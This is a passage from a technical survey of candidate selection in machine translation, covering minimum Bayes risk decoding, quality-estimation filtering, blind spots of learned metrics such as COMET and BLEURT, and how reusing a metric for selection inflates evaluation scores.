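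The part of a metric's score that depends only on the candidate may also be correct. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that COMET and MetricX learn comparison and quality estimation at the same time. In the meeting example, the wrong translations led by 0.84 to 0.76, so a utility that used the source to give translations with the right day a bonus of more than 0.08 would have reversed the result. A purely relative measure of similarity would remove both the bias and this benefit.

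### What the theory guarantees

Ichihara and colleagues asked how fast MBR decoding approaches the best possible choice as the number of samples n grows. The best choice y* is the translation with the highest average utility over everything human translators might write. Write u_h for that average. The regret is how much of it the system loses by choosing its own translation ŷ:

$$\text{Regret} = u_h(y^*) - u_h(\hat{y})$$

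They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{Regret} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d \ln d}}{n} + 2W$$

The first two terms come from using a finite sample and shrink as n grows. For large n the square-root term dominates, so halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples. Here d is the number of dimensions in which the utility represents a sentence. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into that of human translators. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce W. If a model misreads a sentence 70% of the time, its distribution for that sentence is far from the human one, and about 70% of a large sample will contain the misreading.

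The result explains why a thousand samples can be useful even though the number of possible translations is vastly larger, but it is a weak numerical guarantee. With d = 768, a common size for such representations, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the first two terms add up to about 2.7, although the regret can't exceed 1. It would take about 2,850 samples to bring them below 1, even for a perfect translation model. The paper's simulation used d = 4 and artificial data, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't show the bound to be tight.

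The proof also assumes that the utility is an inner product, meaning that it turns each sentence into a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Some versions of BERTScore, a similarity metric, work this way, but COMET and MetricX don't, so the theorem doesn't cover the metrics that translation systems mostly use. The theorem covers plain random sampling, and an appendix addresses temperature, but neither covers epsilon sampling.

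For exploits, the main gap is in the definition of regret, which uses the utility itself to define the best translation. If the metric badly overrates a candidate against every human reference, that candidate may be y*, and a system that outputs it has zero regret. Ichihara and colleagues partly address this with a second bound for a system that uses an imperfect utility in place of the true one. This bound has an extra term for the difference between the two utilities, which does not change with the number of samples. That agrees with the simpler argument above, in which averaging does not remove b(y).

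Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, treat the pseudo-references as a panel of judges who each score every candidate. For one candidate, let h be the quality that humans would give it, u_j its utility against pseudo-reference j, and ū the average of these utilities. Then

$$(h - \bar{u})^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_j (h - u_j)^2}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_j (\bar{u} - u_j)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

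They average this over all candidates. "Bias" here means the typical squared error of a single judge, which is broader than candidate-side bias. According to the equation, the average score has a smaller squared error than a typical single score, and the gap grows as the scores disagree more. If human quality is 0.5 and three pseudo-references give 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.6 and its squared error is 0.01. The typical squared error of one score is 0.037, and the difference of 0.027 comes from the disagreement among the scores.

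Adding a candidate-side bias of 0.2 raises the scores to 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Their diversity stays at 0.027, but the squared error of their average rises to 0.09. Disagreement among pseudo-references therefore can't cancel an error they all share, although Kamigaito and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves.

They show that bias and diversity are hard to improve together. As every score approaches the human score, the scores also approach each other, so diversity vanishes. In experiments on translation, summarisation and image captioning, plain random sampling usually gave the least accurate pseudo-references but sometimes produced the best final choices, a result they attribute to its greater diversity. The final scores came from the same metric as the utility, so the experiments can't show whether human raters would agree.

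One experiment varied the metric by averaging the scores of eight copies of COMET, each trained from a different random starting point. With 64 pseudo-references, the COMET score rose from 85.9 to 86.1 for English–German and from 87.5 to 87.6 for English–Russian. The gain may be small because copies trained on the same ratings make mostly the same errors. Metrics trained on different data might add more, since they are less likely to share candidate-side biases.

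The decomposition also averages the error over all candidates, but a user sees only the winner. If a metric scores 127 candidates perfectly and overrates one by 0.5, its mean squared error is only about 0.002, yet the overrated candidate may well win. Neither theory bounds the chance that the chosen translation is an exploit.

### Cheaper versions

The number of metric calls that MBR decoding needs is much less of a problem than it was. With COMET-22, comparing 512 candidates takes far less time than generating them. For metrics that must process both texts together, several approximations avoid most of the comparisons. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main ones. Cheng and Vlachos start with a few pseudo-references, drop the candidates that look unpromising and make further comparisons only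 for the rest. Vamvas and Sennrich merge all the pseudo-references into one, so each candidate needs only one comparison, though this works only with certain metrics.

Trabelsi and colleagues' own method treats the scores as a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference. It computes a random sixteenth of the cells, estimates the others from patterns in those, and then averages each row as usual. Film recommendation systems fill in missing ratings in much the same way. The method works if a few patterns account for most of the table. As evidence, they report that one pattern dominates, with the second less than 5% as strong. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because any table of positive scores of similar size has one dominant pattern, its average level. How well the method chooses translations is a better test.

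For English–German with 128 samples, completing the table scored 83.63 on COMET-22, against 83.52 for full MBR decoding. Using all 128 candidates with only eight pseudo-references took as many metric calls as completing the table but scored 82.90. Cutting the pool to 32 samples took the same number of calls and matched full MBR decoding at 83.52, and it would also save generation time.

Professional translators ranked the methods differently from COMET-22, which had put the smaller pool first and full MBR decoding third. They checked 65 passages on which the methods disagreed. The methods used 256 samples this time, and all but full MBR decoding again made a sixteenth of the comparisons. The MQM penalty was 1.17 for full MBR decoding, 1.37 for the completed table, 1.57 for the smaller pool and 1.75 for fewer pseudo-references. Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are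 uncertain with only 65 passages.

The poor result for fewer pseudo-references seems to conflict with Freitag and colleagues, who found that five were enough to beat beam search clearly. But they measured this with BLEURT, and beating beam search is easier than matching full MBR decoding. The two-group example suggests another drawback of using so few. If 10% of samples are flawed and the metric overrates them by 0.2, five random pseudo-references will include two or more flawed ones about 8% of the time, which is enough for a flawed candidate to win. With 32 pseudo-references, the chance of drawing enough flawed ones for this to happen is below 0.1%.

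## The view that quality estimation should filter and agreement should choose

QE reranking can avoid an error that most samples share, and MBR decoding can reject an odd translation that a metric overrates. Two-stage selection aims for both benefits by using a QE metric to remove the weaker candidates and MBR decoding to choose among the rest.

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes and colleagues filtered candidates with their tuned reranker, which combined the scores of four QE metrics with the translation model's log-probability. MBR decoding then chose among the M highest-ranked candidates. This saved computation by requiring fewer comparisons, and they also expected averaging over fewer but better pseudo-references to be more accurate.

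Kovacs and colleagues drew 128 samples per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and tried shortlists of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. With one metric in each stage, this takes 144 to 4,224 metric calls per sentence. A shortlist of one is the same as QE reranking and a shortlist of 128 is the same as MBR decoding, so the shortlist size controls how much each metric affects the choice. When they filtered with CometKiwi and compared the shortlisted translations using MetricX, cutting the shortlist from 64 to 4 improved the output's CometKiwi score from 81.0 to 84.6 but worsened its MetricX score from 0.69 to 1.01 (lower is better).

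They tested two pairs of metrics that each came from a single family (MetricX-QE followed by MetricX, and CometKiwi followed by XCOMET) and two pairs that mixed the families (MetricX-QE followed by XCOMET, and CometKiwi followed by MetricX). Other versions used several metrics in one or both stages.

### Why the QE metric goes first

The MetricX model in that study compared each candidate only with the pseudo-references, not with the source. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that a fluent mistranslation can therefore win if enough pseudo-references contain it. A QE metric takes the source as input, so filtering with one can remove such translations before the comparison.

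In the example of the seller whose item has not shipped yet, MBR decoding with MetricX chose a translation in which the item is out of stock. When MetricX-QE first cut the pool to 32 candidates, MBR decoding chose one in which the item is "not yet ready". The rater deducted 10 points for accuracy from the first translation and 5 from the second. The filter may have removed the worse translation, or the smaller set of pseudo-references may have changed the averages.

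Filtering by QE and then choosing by agreement also suits a metric that can tell good translations from bad ones but can't rank the good ones. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) describes a system that uses a QE model to trigger the generation and comparison of alternatives. Choosing among the alternatives with MBR decoding gave better results on every reported metric than choosing with the same QE model. The paper attributes this to QE scores being noisier among similar candidates. Unloading the QE model after the trigger also freed about 680 MB of memory. The experiment didn't test a QE filter, but it supports using QE for coarse decisions and agreement to choose among similar candidates.

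Similar candidates are also a problem for MBR decoding, because a small candidate-side bias can then determine which one it selects. A good filter leaves candidates that are more alike, so such biases may matter more in the second stage.

### When filtering helps and when it harms

The earlier two-group example shows how much the final choice depends on the filter. In that example, similarity is 0.9 within a group and 0.4 across groups, with a bias of b towards flawed translations.

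If 77 of 128 samples (about 60%) share a fluent error and b is zero, the flawed translations average 0.70 and the sound ones 0.60, so MBR decoding alone picks a flawed one. If a QE metric detects the error and ranks the 51 sound translations above the others, the top 32 are all sound, so MBR decoding among those 32 can only choose a sound one.

The filter doesn't have to be this accurate. With no bias, a sound translation would still win if up to 15 of the 32 shortlisted translations were flawed, or up to nine with b = 0.2. QE reranking, by contrast, fails if a single flawed translation gets the top score. But if the QE metric can't detect the error at all, as with a changed digit, filtering leaves about 60% of the shortlist flawed on average, and the system still chooses wrongly.

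In the harmful case, only 13 of the 128 samples are flawed, but the QE metric overrates them. Perhaps they leave out an awkward clause and read more smoothly for it. All 13 enter the best 32, which raises their share from 10% to 41%. With b = 0.2, the averages change as follows:

- before filtering: flawed 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.65, sound 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.85
- after filtering: flawed 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.2 = 0.80, sound 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.70

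MBR decoding alone would have chosen a sound translation. The filter turned a small minority into one large enough to win.

Changing the size of the shortlist can avoid both failures. In the harmful case, the 13 flawed translations make up less than 30% of a shortlist of 44 or more, and they must exceed 30% to win. In the helpful case, again with b = 0.2, the flawed share stays below 30% for shortlists of up to 72. A shortlist of 64 would therefore succeed in both cases, while a shortlist of 32 would succeed only in the helpful case. A real system doesn't know how many of its samples are flawed, so it can't work out the right size this way.

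### Filtering candidates, pseudo-references or both

In the harmful case, the filter causes harm by changing the pseudo-references. A system can avoid this by filtering only the candidates. If it scores the 32 shortlisted candidates against all 128 samples, the share of flawed pseudo-references stays at 10%, the averages return to 0.65 and 0.85, and a sound translation wins. This takes 4,224 calls instead of 1,152.

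An alternative that needs less compute is to compare the shortlist with 32 samples drawn at random from the full pool, which again takes 1,152 calls. A flawed translation could win only if at least ten of the 13 flawed samples were among those 32, which happens less than 0.02% of the time.

Neither change is safe in general, because an unfiltered set of pseudo-references brings back any error that most samples share. The next table shows which type of translation wins in four situations, with a shortlist of 32 from a pool of 128. The first two rows assume no bias.

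| Situation | No filter | Filter both sets | Filter candidates only | Filter pseudo-references only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 samples share an error, and none of them enters the shortlist | Flawed | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| 77 samples share an error, and five of them enter the shortlist | Flawed | Sound | Flawed | Sound |
| QE overrates 13 flawed samples (b = 0.2), and all of them enter the shortlist | Sound | Flawed | Sound | Flawed |
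| One flawed sample has a large bias (b = 0.55) but a low QE score | Flawed | Sound | Sound | Flawed |

In the second row, the filter removes most of the flawed candidates, but the five that remain still score well against the 77 flawed pseudo-references. Even one flawed candidate in the shortlist would win. In the last row, the utility overrates one bad translation so much that it beats the sound ones despite resembling none of them. Filtering the pseudo-references doesn't help, because the bad translation is still a candidate.

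The best design depends on which errors are common. Filtering the pseudo-references helps against frequent errors that the QE metric can detect, and filtering the candidates helps against rare ones. When the QE metric overrates a group of flawed translations, the harm comes from filtering the pseudo-references.

Published experiments on pseudo-references have also had mixed results. When Lyu and colleagues kept only the 17 pseudo-references with the best QE scores, MBR decoding improved greatly, but their pool was very poor. *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding* (2024) held the candidates fixed and changed only how the system generated the pseudo-references. For German–English, the COMET score was 57.24 with pseudo-references from beam search and 58.77 with unrestricted random samples. Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that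 together hold a set share of the probability, scored 57.82 when that share was 60% and 59.65 when it was 90%.

Beam search output is usually better than a random sample, yet here it made worse pseudo-references. A likely reason is that it covers too few of the ways to translate a sentence. A strict QE filter could narrow the set in a similar way, or it might keep varied translations that score well. The experiment didn't use a QE filter, so it doesn't show which would happen.

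A system can also weight pseudo-references instead of keeping or dropping them. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) splits the MBR score into four factors and varies how much each one counts. Two of the factors are a weight for each candidate and a weight for each pseudo-reference. A pseudo-reference's weight is its share of the total utility in the table of comparisons, so a sample that matches many candidates counts for more. These weights come from the utility, not from a QE metric.

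The experiments covered 12 translation test sets, with 256 samples per sentence. Emphasising the typical pseudo-references steadily improved results when the utility was BLEU or BERTScore. With COMET, the effect sometimes depended on the test set, and changing the weight on the candidates made little difference. The evaluation used the same metrics as the selection, and the plots give standardised scores, so the results don't show how large the gains were or whether a human rater would notice them.

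Fernandes and colleagues filter both sets, as do Kovacs and colleagues. Kovacs and colleagues cite two papers by Deguchi and co-authors, one of them a submission to WMT 2023, that filter pseudo-references with a QE metric. They also cite methods that filter with a second reference-based metric instead. Filtering with a reference-based metric can save computation, but it does little against an error that most samples share unless the metric also takes the source as input.

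Shared-task systems have combined the steps in other ways. *Choose the Final Translation from NMT and LLM Hypotheses Using MBR Decoding* (2024), the HW-TSC team's submission to WMT 2024, pools translations from a conventional model and a language model and uses MBR decoding to choose among them. Pooling can partly replace a filter. If one model misreads a sentence in 70% of its samples and the other in 10%, an equal mix has the error in 40%, which is no longer a majority. Pooling doesn't help in this way when both models make the same mistake. The system in *In the Blind* follows QE scoring with repair by a language model instead of MBR decoding.

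These systems differ in their models, training data and candidate pools as well as in their selection rules, so their rankings are weak evidence about the filter. Candidate pools can differ even within one study. Fernandes and colleagues gave their rerankers 200 candidates and plain MBR decoding only 50, so the larger pool may account for part of the two-stage system's higher automatic scores. A cleaner ablation would keep the pool and the utility fixed and compare filtering the candidates, the pseudo-references, both or neither.

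### Whether the second stage is an independent check

The case for two stages is strongest if the second metric is unlikely to overrate the same translations as the first. Suppose each metric badly overrates 10% of flawed translations, and a pool contains 13 flawed translations. If the metrics' errors are independent, each flawed translation has a 1% chance of being badly overrated by both, and there is a 12% chance that the pool contains at least one such translation. If the metrics overrate exactly the same translations, that chance rises to 75%.

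Real pairs of metrics probably lie between these extremes. MetricX and MetricX-QE come from the same developers and were trained largely on the same human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues also used perfect MetricX-QE scores to choose the example translations in Gemini's prompt, so MetricX-QE had some influence on the samples. In the system that Fernandes and colleagues gave to human raters, the filter combined four metrics, including COMET-QE, with weights fitted to maximise COMET, and COMET was then the utility. If COMET overrates some kind of translation, fitting the weights this way makes the filter favour it too.

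Correlations with human ratings give a rough test of whether two metrics are independent. If the metrics are about equally good and make different errors, their average should correlate with human ratings better than either does alone. Kovacs and colleagues report correlations for six language pairs. Averaging MetricX, computed against pseudo-references, with MetricX-QE beat the better of the two in only two pairs, and by no more than 0.013. Averaging three reference-based metrics from the COMET family beat the best of the three in five pairs, by up to 0.016, so related metrics don't share all their errors. But most of the rated translations had been selected by one of the selection rules, which makes them an unusual sample for measuring correlation.

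BLEURT belongs to neither family, so it is another rough check. The next table gives the BLEURT scores of the selected translations, averaged over 14 language pairs, with a shortlist of 32. Higher scores are better.

| Filter, then utility | QE reranking with the filter's metric | MBR decoding with the utility | Two-stage selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE, then MetricX | 75.6 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
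| CometKiwi, then XCOMET | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| MetricX-QE, then XCOMET | 75.6 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| CometKiwi, then MetricX | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.3 |

Every combination scored higher than either of its metrics alone. The largest gain came from a pair of metrics from different families, as expected if the families were independent, but the other such pair gained no more than CometKiwi with XCOMET. The best pair only matched greedy decoding, which also scored 77.3 on this measure. BLEURT was also trained on human ratings, so it may share some errors with both families.

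Using several metrics in the second stage is a stronger way to make it independent. Kovacs and colleagues tested a version that kept MetricX-QE as the filter for most languages but replaced MetricX in the second stage with a mix that included COMET-22, BLEURT and YiSi. Human raters found fewer or less serious errors in its output. The filter makes such a mix practical to compute. With a shortlist of 32, four reference-based metrics need 4,096 comparisons per sentence, a quarter of what a single metric needs to compare all 128 samples with one another.

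## The view that the metric's blind spots matter more than the selection rule

QE reranking, MBR decoding and two-stage selection all rely on learned metrics, so none of them can reject a translation for an error that its metrics don't detect. On this view, a better metric improves translations more than a better selection rule does. The human ratings that Freitag, Grangier and colleagues collected in 2022 fit this view, since MBR decoding did better or worse than beam search depending on which metric it used as its utility function.

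A stronger claim is that MBR decoding is a way to find a metric's blind spots. It scores many varied candidates, including some with errors that rarely appear in ordinary system output, and returns the highest-scoring one. If the chosen translations keep containing the same kind of error, the metric probably penalises that error too little.

### Wrong numbers under COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used the method this way to examine COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained two small translation models, German to English and English to German, and drew 100 samples per sentence without discarding unlikely tokens. Each sample served as both candidate and pseudo-reference. The utilities were BLEU, chrF++ (chrF that also counts words), a 2020 version of COMET trained on DA ratings, and a 2021 version trained on MQM ratings.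 The test set had about 1,000 news sentences in each direction.

A reading of the output showed that MBR decoding with COMET often chose translations with wrong numbers or names. One German sentence says that a musician called Green left his band in 1970. MBR decoding with chrF++ kept the year, but with COMET it chose a translation that says 1980. In several such cases, most of the 100 samples had the right number.

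To measure the problem, they used a script that compares the numbers in each translation with those in the source. A score of 100 means a perfect match, but even human translations score lower because the script counts "fifteen" for "15" as a mismatch. They therefore checked every mismatch in the MBR output by hand. The last column gives the genuine errors as a share of all the numbers in the source or the translation.

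| Output | Number match, German–English | Number match, English–German | Genuine number errors, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 93.24 | 93.46 | – |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | – |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.34 | 89.14 | 7.2% |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.35 | 77.10 | 16.6% |

The version trained on MQM ratings did worst, so training on professional translators' error marks did not make COMET sensitive to numbers. The results for people's names were less consistent. The 2020 version matched BLEU on translations into English but did much worse on translations into German.

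A second experiment measured how sensitive the 2020 version is to each kind of error. Amrhein and Sennrich changed one thing in a human translation and recorded how far its average score against the 100 samples fell. The changes included adding, deleting or replacing a digit in a number or a letter in a word, and swapping the whole number or word for another. The researchers then repeated the test by changing beam search output and scoring it against two human translations.

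| Change | Drop in score against 100 samples | Drop in score against two human translations |
|---|---|---|
| To a number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| To a name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| To an ordinary noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |
| Source copied instead of translated | 0.593 and 1.449 | 0.472 and 1.350 |
| Unrelated sentence | 1.277 and 1.560 | 1.907 and 2.055 |

The last two rows give the German–English result first and the English–German result second. COMET easily detected output that was not a translation, but changing a noun lowered the score about six times as much as changing a number. Human references made COMET more sensitive to every change except copying, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number. Poor pseudo-references therefore explain only part of the problem.

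Replacing a single digit, as in 1980 for 1970, lowered the COMET score by 0.024 for translations into English and 0.011 for translations into German, whereas the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore be chosen because its wording is slightly closer to that of the other samples.

An earlier test at WMT 2021 was more reassuring, because COMET mostly scored a correct alternative translation above one with swapped numbers. But Amrhein and Sennrich point out that a real pool of candidates seldom contains a perfect translation alongside copies that differ in one detail. Most candidates have some flaw, so the outcome depends on how heavily the metric penalizes one kind of error relative to another.

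The effect of a blind spot also depends on how often the translation model makes the error. Suppose that 5% of samples have a wrong number and that the metric ignores numbers. If those samples are otherwise as good as the rest, the system outputs a wrong number about 5% of the time, whatever the selection rule or pool size. Selection leaves the error rate unchanged, whereas it would raise the rate if the metric overrated translations with wrong numbers. Comparing the 7.2% and 16.6% with the error rate of a random sample would show whether COMET ignored the errors or overrated translations that contained them.

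### Retraining as a partial repair

A metric might miss wrong numbers because its training data contained too few of them. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich introduced an error into a number or a name in about 61,000 machine translations, lowered each translation's rating by a fixed penalty, and retrained COMET on these and about 640,000 original examples. They tried penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the standardised rating scale.

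The version of COMET trained with the largest penalty reacted more strongly to several kinds of number and name errors than to the same changes in nouns, but it still reacted much less to a replaced digit than to a replaced letter in a noun. Using this version for MBR decoding raised the number match from 90.34 to 92.65 into English and from 89.14 to 90.17 into German. The new English score is between those for chrF++ and BLEU, and the new German score is below both. Adding more artificial examples didn't help. The researchers suspect that the pretrained language model inside COMET represents different numbers in nearly the same way, which would be hard to undo with fine-tuning.

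Retraining changed COMET's correlation with human ratings of whole systems by 0.006 or less on average. That correlation is a standard test of a metric, but it barely reflected the blind spot or its partial repair. A metric can therefore do well on such tests and still be unreliable at identifying which sample has the right year.

### Translations that score well against any reference

Training a translation model to maximise a metric searches for exploits more aggressively than choosing among samples does, because over many updates the model can learn to produce text that it would almost never have generated before. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with minimum risk training in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. For each source sentence, the translation model generates 12 candidates, the metric scores them against a human reference, and training shifts probability towards the high-scoring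 candidates.

When Yan and colleagues trained an English–German model to maximise BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned negative. The model had learned to output a garbled German hotel review that praises the location and the staff. Two nearly identical versions of it made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.869 against the reference "123", 0.897 against "a" and 0.834 against "May the sunshine always be with you". They call such texts universal translations.

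A universal translation is an extreme case of candidate-side bias, and averaging over pseudo-references doesn't remove that bias. If such a translation were in the candidate pool, MBR decoding with BLEURT would probably choose it.

A selection rule can choose the hotel review only if the pool contains it, though. If an ordinary model gave the review a probability of one in a million for a news sentence, a pool of 1,024 samples would contain it about 0.1% of the time. Sampling from a model that wasn't trained to optimise the metric therefore protects against this. A system that optimises BLEURT in training and then uses it for selection would lose that protection.

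Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review partly to the translation data, which contains many similar reviews and so makes such text easy for the model to generate. They suggest that biases in BLEURT's training data explain why it scores the review highly. When they optimised a German–English model for another metric, BARTScore, it produced strings of the word "Mallorca".

BLEURT caused no collapse for translation into English, and COMET and the related metric UniTE caused none in any of the six language directions. However, the experiment identifies a failure by a drop in the other metrics' scores, so a flaw shared by all the metrics would look like an improvement.

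Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the test translations by their entropy, which is 11.55 bits when all 3,003 are different. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, as if the model were choosing among only about 96 sentences, while both combinations gave 11.55. Combining metrics serves the same purpose as the mix of utilities that Kovacs and colleagues tested in MBR decoding.

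### Overfitting under every utility tested

Universal translations are an extreme case, but a utility can also rise more than quality does in ordinary output. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) tested five utilities on English–German, with 256 candidates per sentence from a 418-million-parameter model. The table shows the change from the paper's baseline without MBR decoding to MBR decoding with 256 pseudo-references. The last column averages the changes in all metrics except the utility, after putting them on a common scale.

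| Utility | Change in the utility's own score | Change in BLEU | Change in CometKiwi | Average change in the other metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.90 | +0.90 | −0.51 | +0.06 |
| chrF | +2.05 | +0.09 | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| BLEURT | +7.36 | −1.38 | +1.23 | +0.34 |
| COMET | +8.00 | −0.50 | +4.86 | +0.87 |
| BERTScore | +1.92 | +0.04 | −0.12 | +0.38 |

They conclude that overfitting occurs with every utility. Each utility's score rose more than the other metrics generally did, and two variants of MBR decoding showed the same pattern. But selecting translations by a metric tends to raise that metric most, even when the translations really are better. The other metrics also rose on average in all five rows. These results are good evidence that the utility overstates the improvement, but weak evidence that the translations got worse.

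The effect of pool size remains unclear. Soetedjo and colleagues argue that a larger search gives MBR decoding more opportunities to exploit the utility. In this experiment they kept the candidates fixed and increased only the number of pseudo-references, from 4 to 256, which improved scores on every metric for all five utilities. Testing their argument would require changing the number of candidates.

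Like the method of Trabelsi and colleagues, their remedy works on the table of utilities, which it treats as a mixture of agreement and noise:

1. Compute the full table and standardise it with a single mean and standard deviation, which doesn't change the ranking of the candidates.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write the table as a sum of patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern multiplies one number per candidate by one number per pseudo-reference.
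3. Keep the strongest k patterns, with k between 1 and 3, and discard the rest.
4. Average each candidate's row in the simplified table and output the candidate with the highest average.

With BLEURT as the utility and 256 pseudo-references, keeping one pattern lowered the BLEURT score by 1.01 points but raised the average of the other metrics by 0.210 on the common scale. The gain fell to 0.124 with two patterns and 0.063 with three. With COMET as the utility, the gain was at most 0.032, and with BLEU, results got slightly worse at every setting. One pattern accounted for 76.5% of the variation in COMET's tables but 48.4% in BLEU's, which may explain why BLEU's tables are harder to simplify without losing useful information.

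The algebra shows which errors the method can remove. Write m_ij for the standardised utility of candidate i against pseudo-reference j, and m̂_ij for the same cell after simplification. Then

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_j \hat{m}_{ij} = \sum_j w_j \, m_{ij}$$

The weights w_j come from the patterns the method keeps and are the same for every candidate. The method therefore amounts to MBR decoding with some pseudo-references counting more than others, much like the weighting that Sakai and colleagues studied. It can reduce the influence of unusual pseudo-references, but if a metric overrates a candidate by the same amount b against every pseudo-reference, the new score still contains b times the sum of the weights.

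This remedy would thus do little against a universal translation, because reweighting columns barely affects a row whose scores are all high. The hotel review scored at least 0.83 against three unrelated references, while the best BLEURT score among the 256 candidates, measured against the human reference, averaged only 0.68. The gains in the experiment must come from reducing other kinds of error. Human raters have yet to confirm those gains, since Soetedjo and colleagues used only automatic metrics.

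### Evaluation with the same metric or a relative of it

If a system chooses translations with COMET, a high COMET score afterwards is partly a result of the selection. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. It is direct when a metric is used to pick the output and indirect when it is used to pick the training data. The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric, but that works only if the two metrics don't make the same errors.

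They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a language model built for translation, to test direct interference, with 20 candidates per sentence. The table shows results for English–Chinese, where the effects were strongest. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the other metrics.

| Output | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
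| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Each utility gave higher scores to its own selections. COMET-22 and BLEURT also disagreed about each other's selections, but agreed in the other three language directions. CometKiwi and MetricX scored both sets of selections above the greedy decoding output, which could mean that the translations were better or that the learned metrics share biases.

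To see what interference changes, Pombal and colleagues compared two kinds of improvement sentence by sentence. When a 70-billion-parameter model replaced the 7-billion one, with no metric choosing the output, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for over 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from MBR decoding with COMET, they agreed on about 63%. Agreement fell only moderately, but in nearly all the disagreements, roughly 33% of sentences, COMET now scored the new translation higher and chrF the old one.

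That shift was large enough to change how average scores should be interpreted. On sentences where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost two points. In ordinary comparisons between systems, a difference of that size would mean that human raters prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. Under interference, the same difference may reflect much less improvement, or none.

Because chrF penalises valid rewording, disagreement with it doesn't prove that a translation is worse, so human ratings from WMT 2024 are better evidence. Pombal and colleagues compared score differences for GPT-4 and for the larger Tower-v2 model, which chose its output by MBR decoding with COMET. They again found that COMET scored Tower-v2 too high relative to the human ratings.

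Choosing with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in the same direction as choosing with COMET, but less. The two metrics' scores correlate at 0.75 on single sentences, partly because the metrics were trained on similar data. Switching to a related metric may therefore reduce interference without removing it.

Interference was milder when the metric was used indirectly, to filter training data. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 80,000 sentence pairs that a QE metric had selected from 10 million. Each metric was biased towards the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics still scored models trained on selected data above those trained on random data. Filtering with CometKiwi improved scores on every reported metric in all the language pairs. The difference is probably because selection at translation time affects each output more directly.

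### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

Pombal and colleagues report that Tower-v2 ranked first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs at WMT 2024, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them. Its lower human ranking shows that the automatic scores overstated its lead, not that its translations were bad or that greedy decoding would have done better.

Other learned metrics did not correct the mistake. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric's comparisons between Tower-v2 and the other systems matched human comparisons, with 1 being a perfect match. COMET scored 0.828, slightly ahead of MetricX and CometKiwi at 0.822 and XCOMET at 0.820. Although chrF is less closely related to COMET, it scored only 0.596 because it is a worse metric overall. An evaluator has to choose between accurate metrics that share biases and a more independent one that is often wrong.

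Their own correction, MINTADJUST, replaces the distorted score with a prediction:

1. Take translations from a system that didn't use COMET to choose its output.
2. Train a regression model to predict COMET's score for each translation from chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
3. Apply the model to the system that did use COMET, and report the prediction instead of the real COMET score.

MINTADJUST needs no human ratings. It matched human judgments slightly better than COMET did when comparing Tower-v2 with other strong systems (0.685 against 0.678), but there was almost no difference over all systems (0.8278 against 0.8277). A version that used only reference-based metrics as inputs and was trained on all the other systems reached 0.866, a larger gain, but this was the best of many configurations tried on the same test data. If none of the input metrics penalizes a wrong number, the prediction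 won't either. MINTADJUST also corrects only the evaluation, so users still receive the translation that COMET chose.

We can't tell from the preliminary WMT 2025 ranking whether the discrepancy recurred, because it contains no human ratings. Kocmi and colleagues combined three learned metrics with two language-model judges to limit the advantage of systems that rerank their output. They acknowledge that learned metrics often agree with one another, and that some participants had trained their systems on one of the judging methods.

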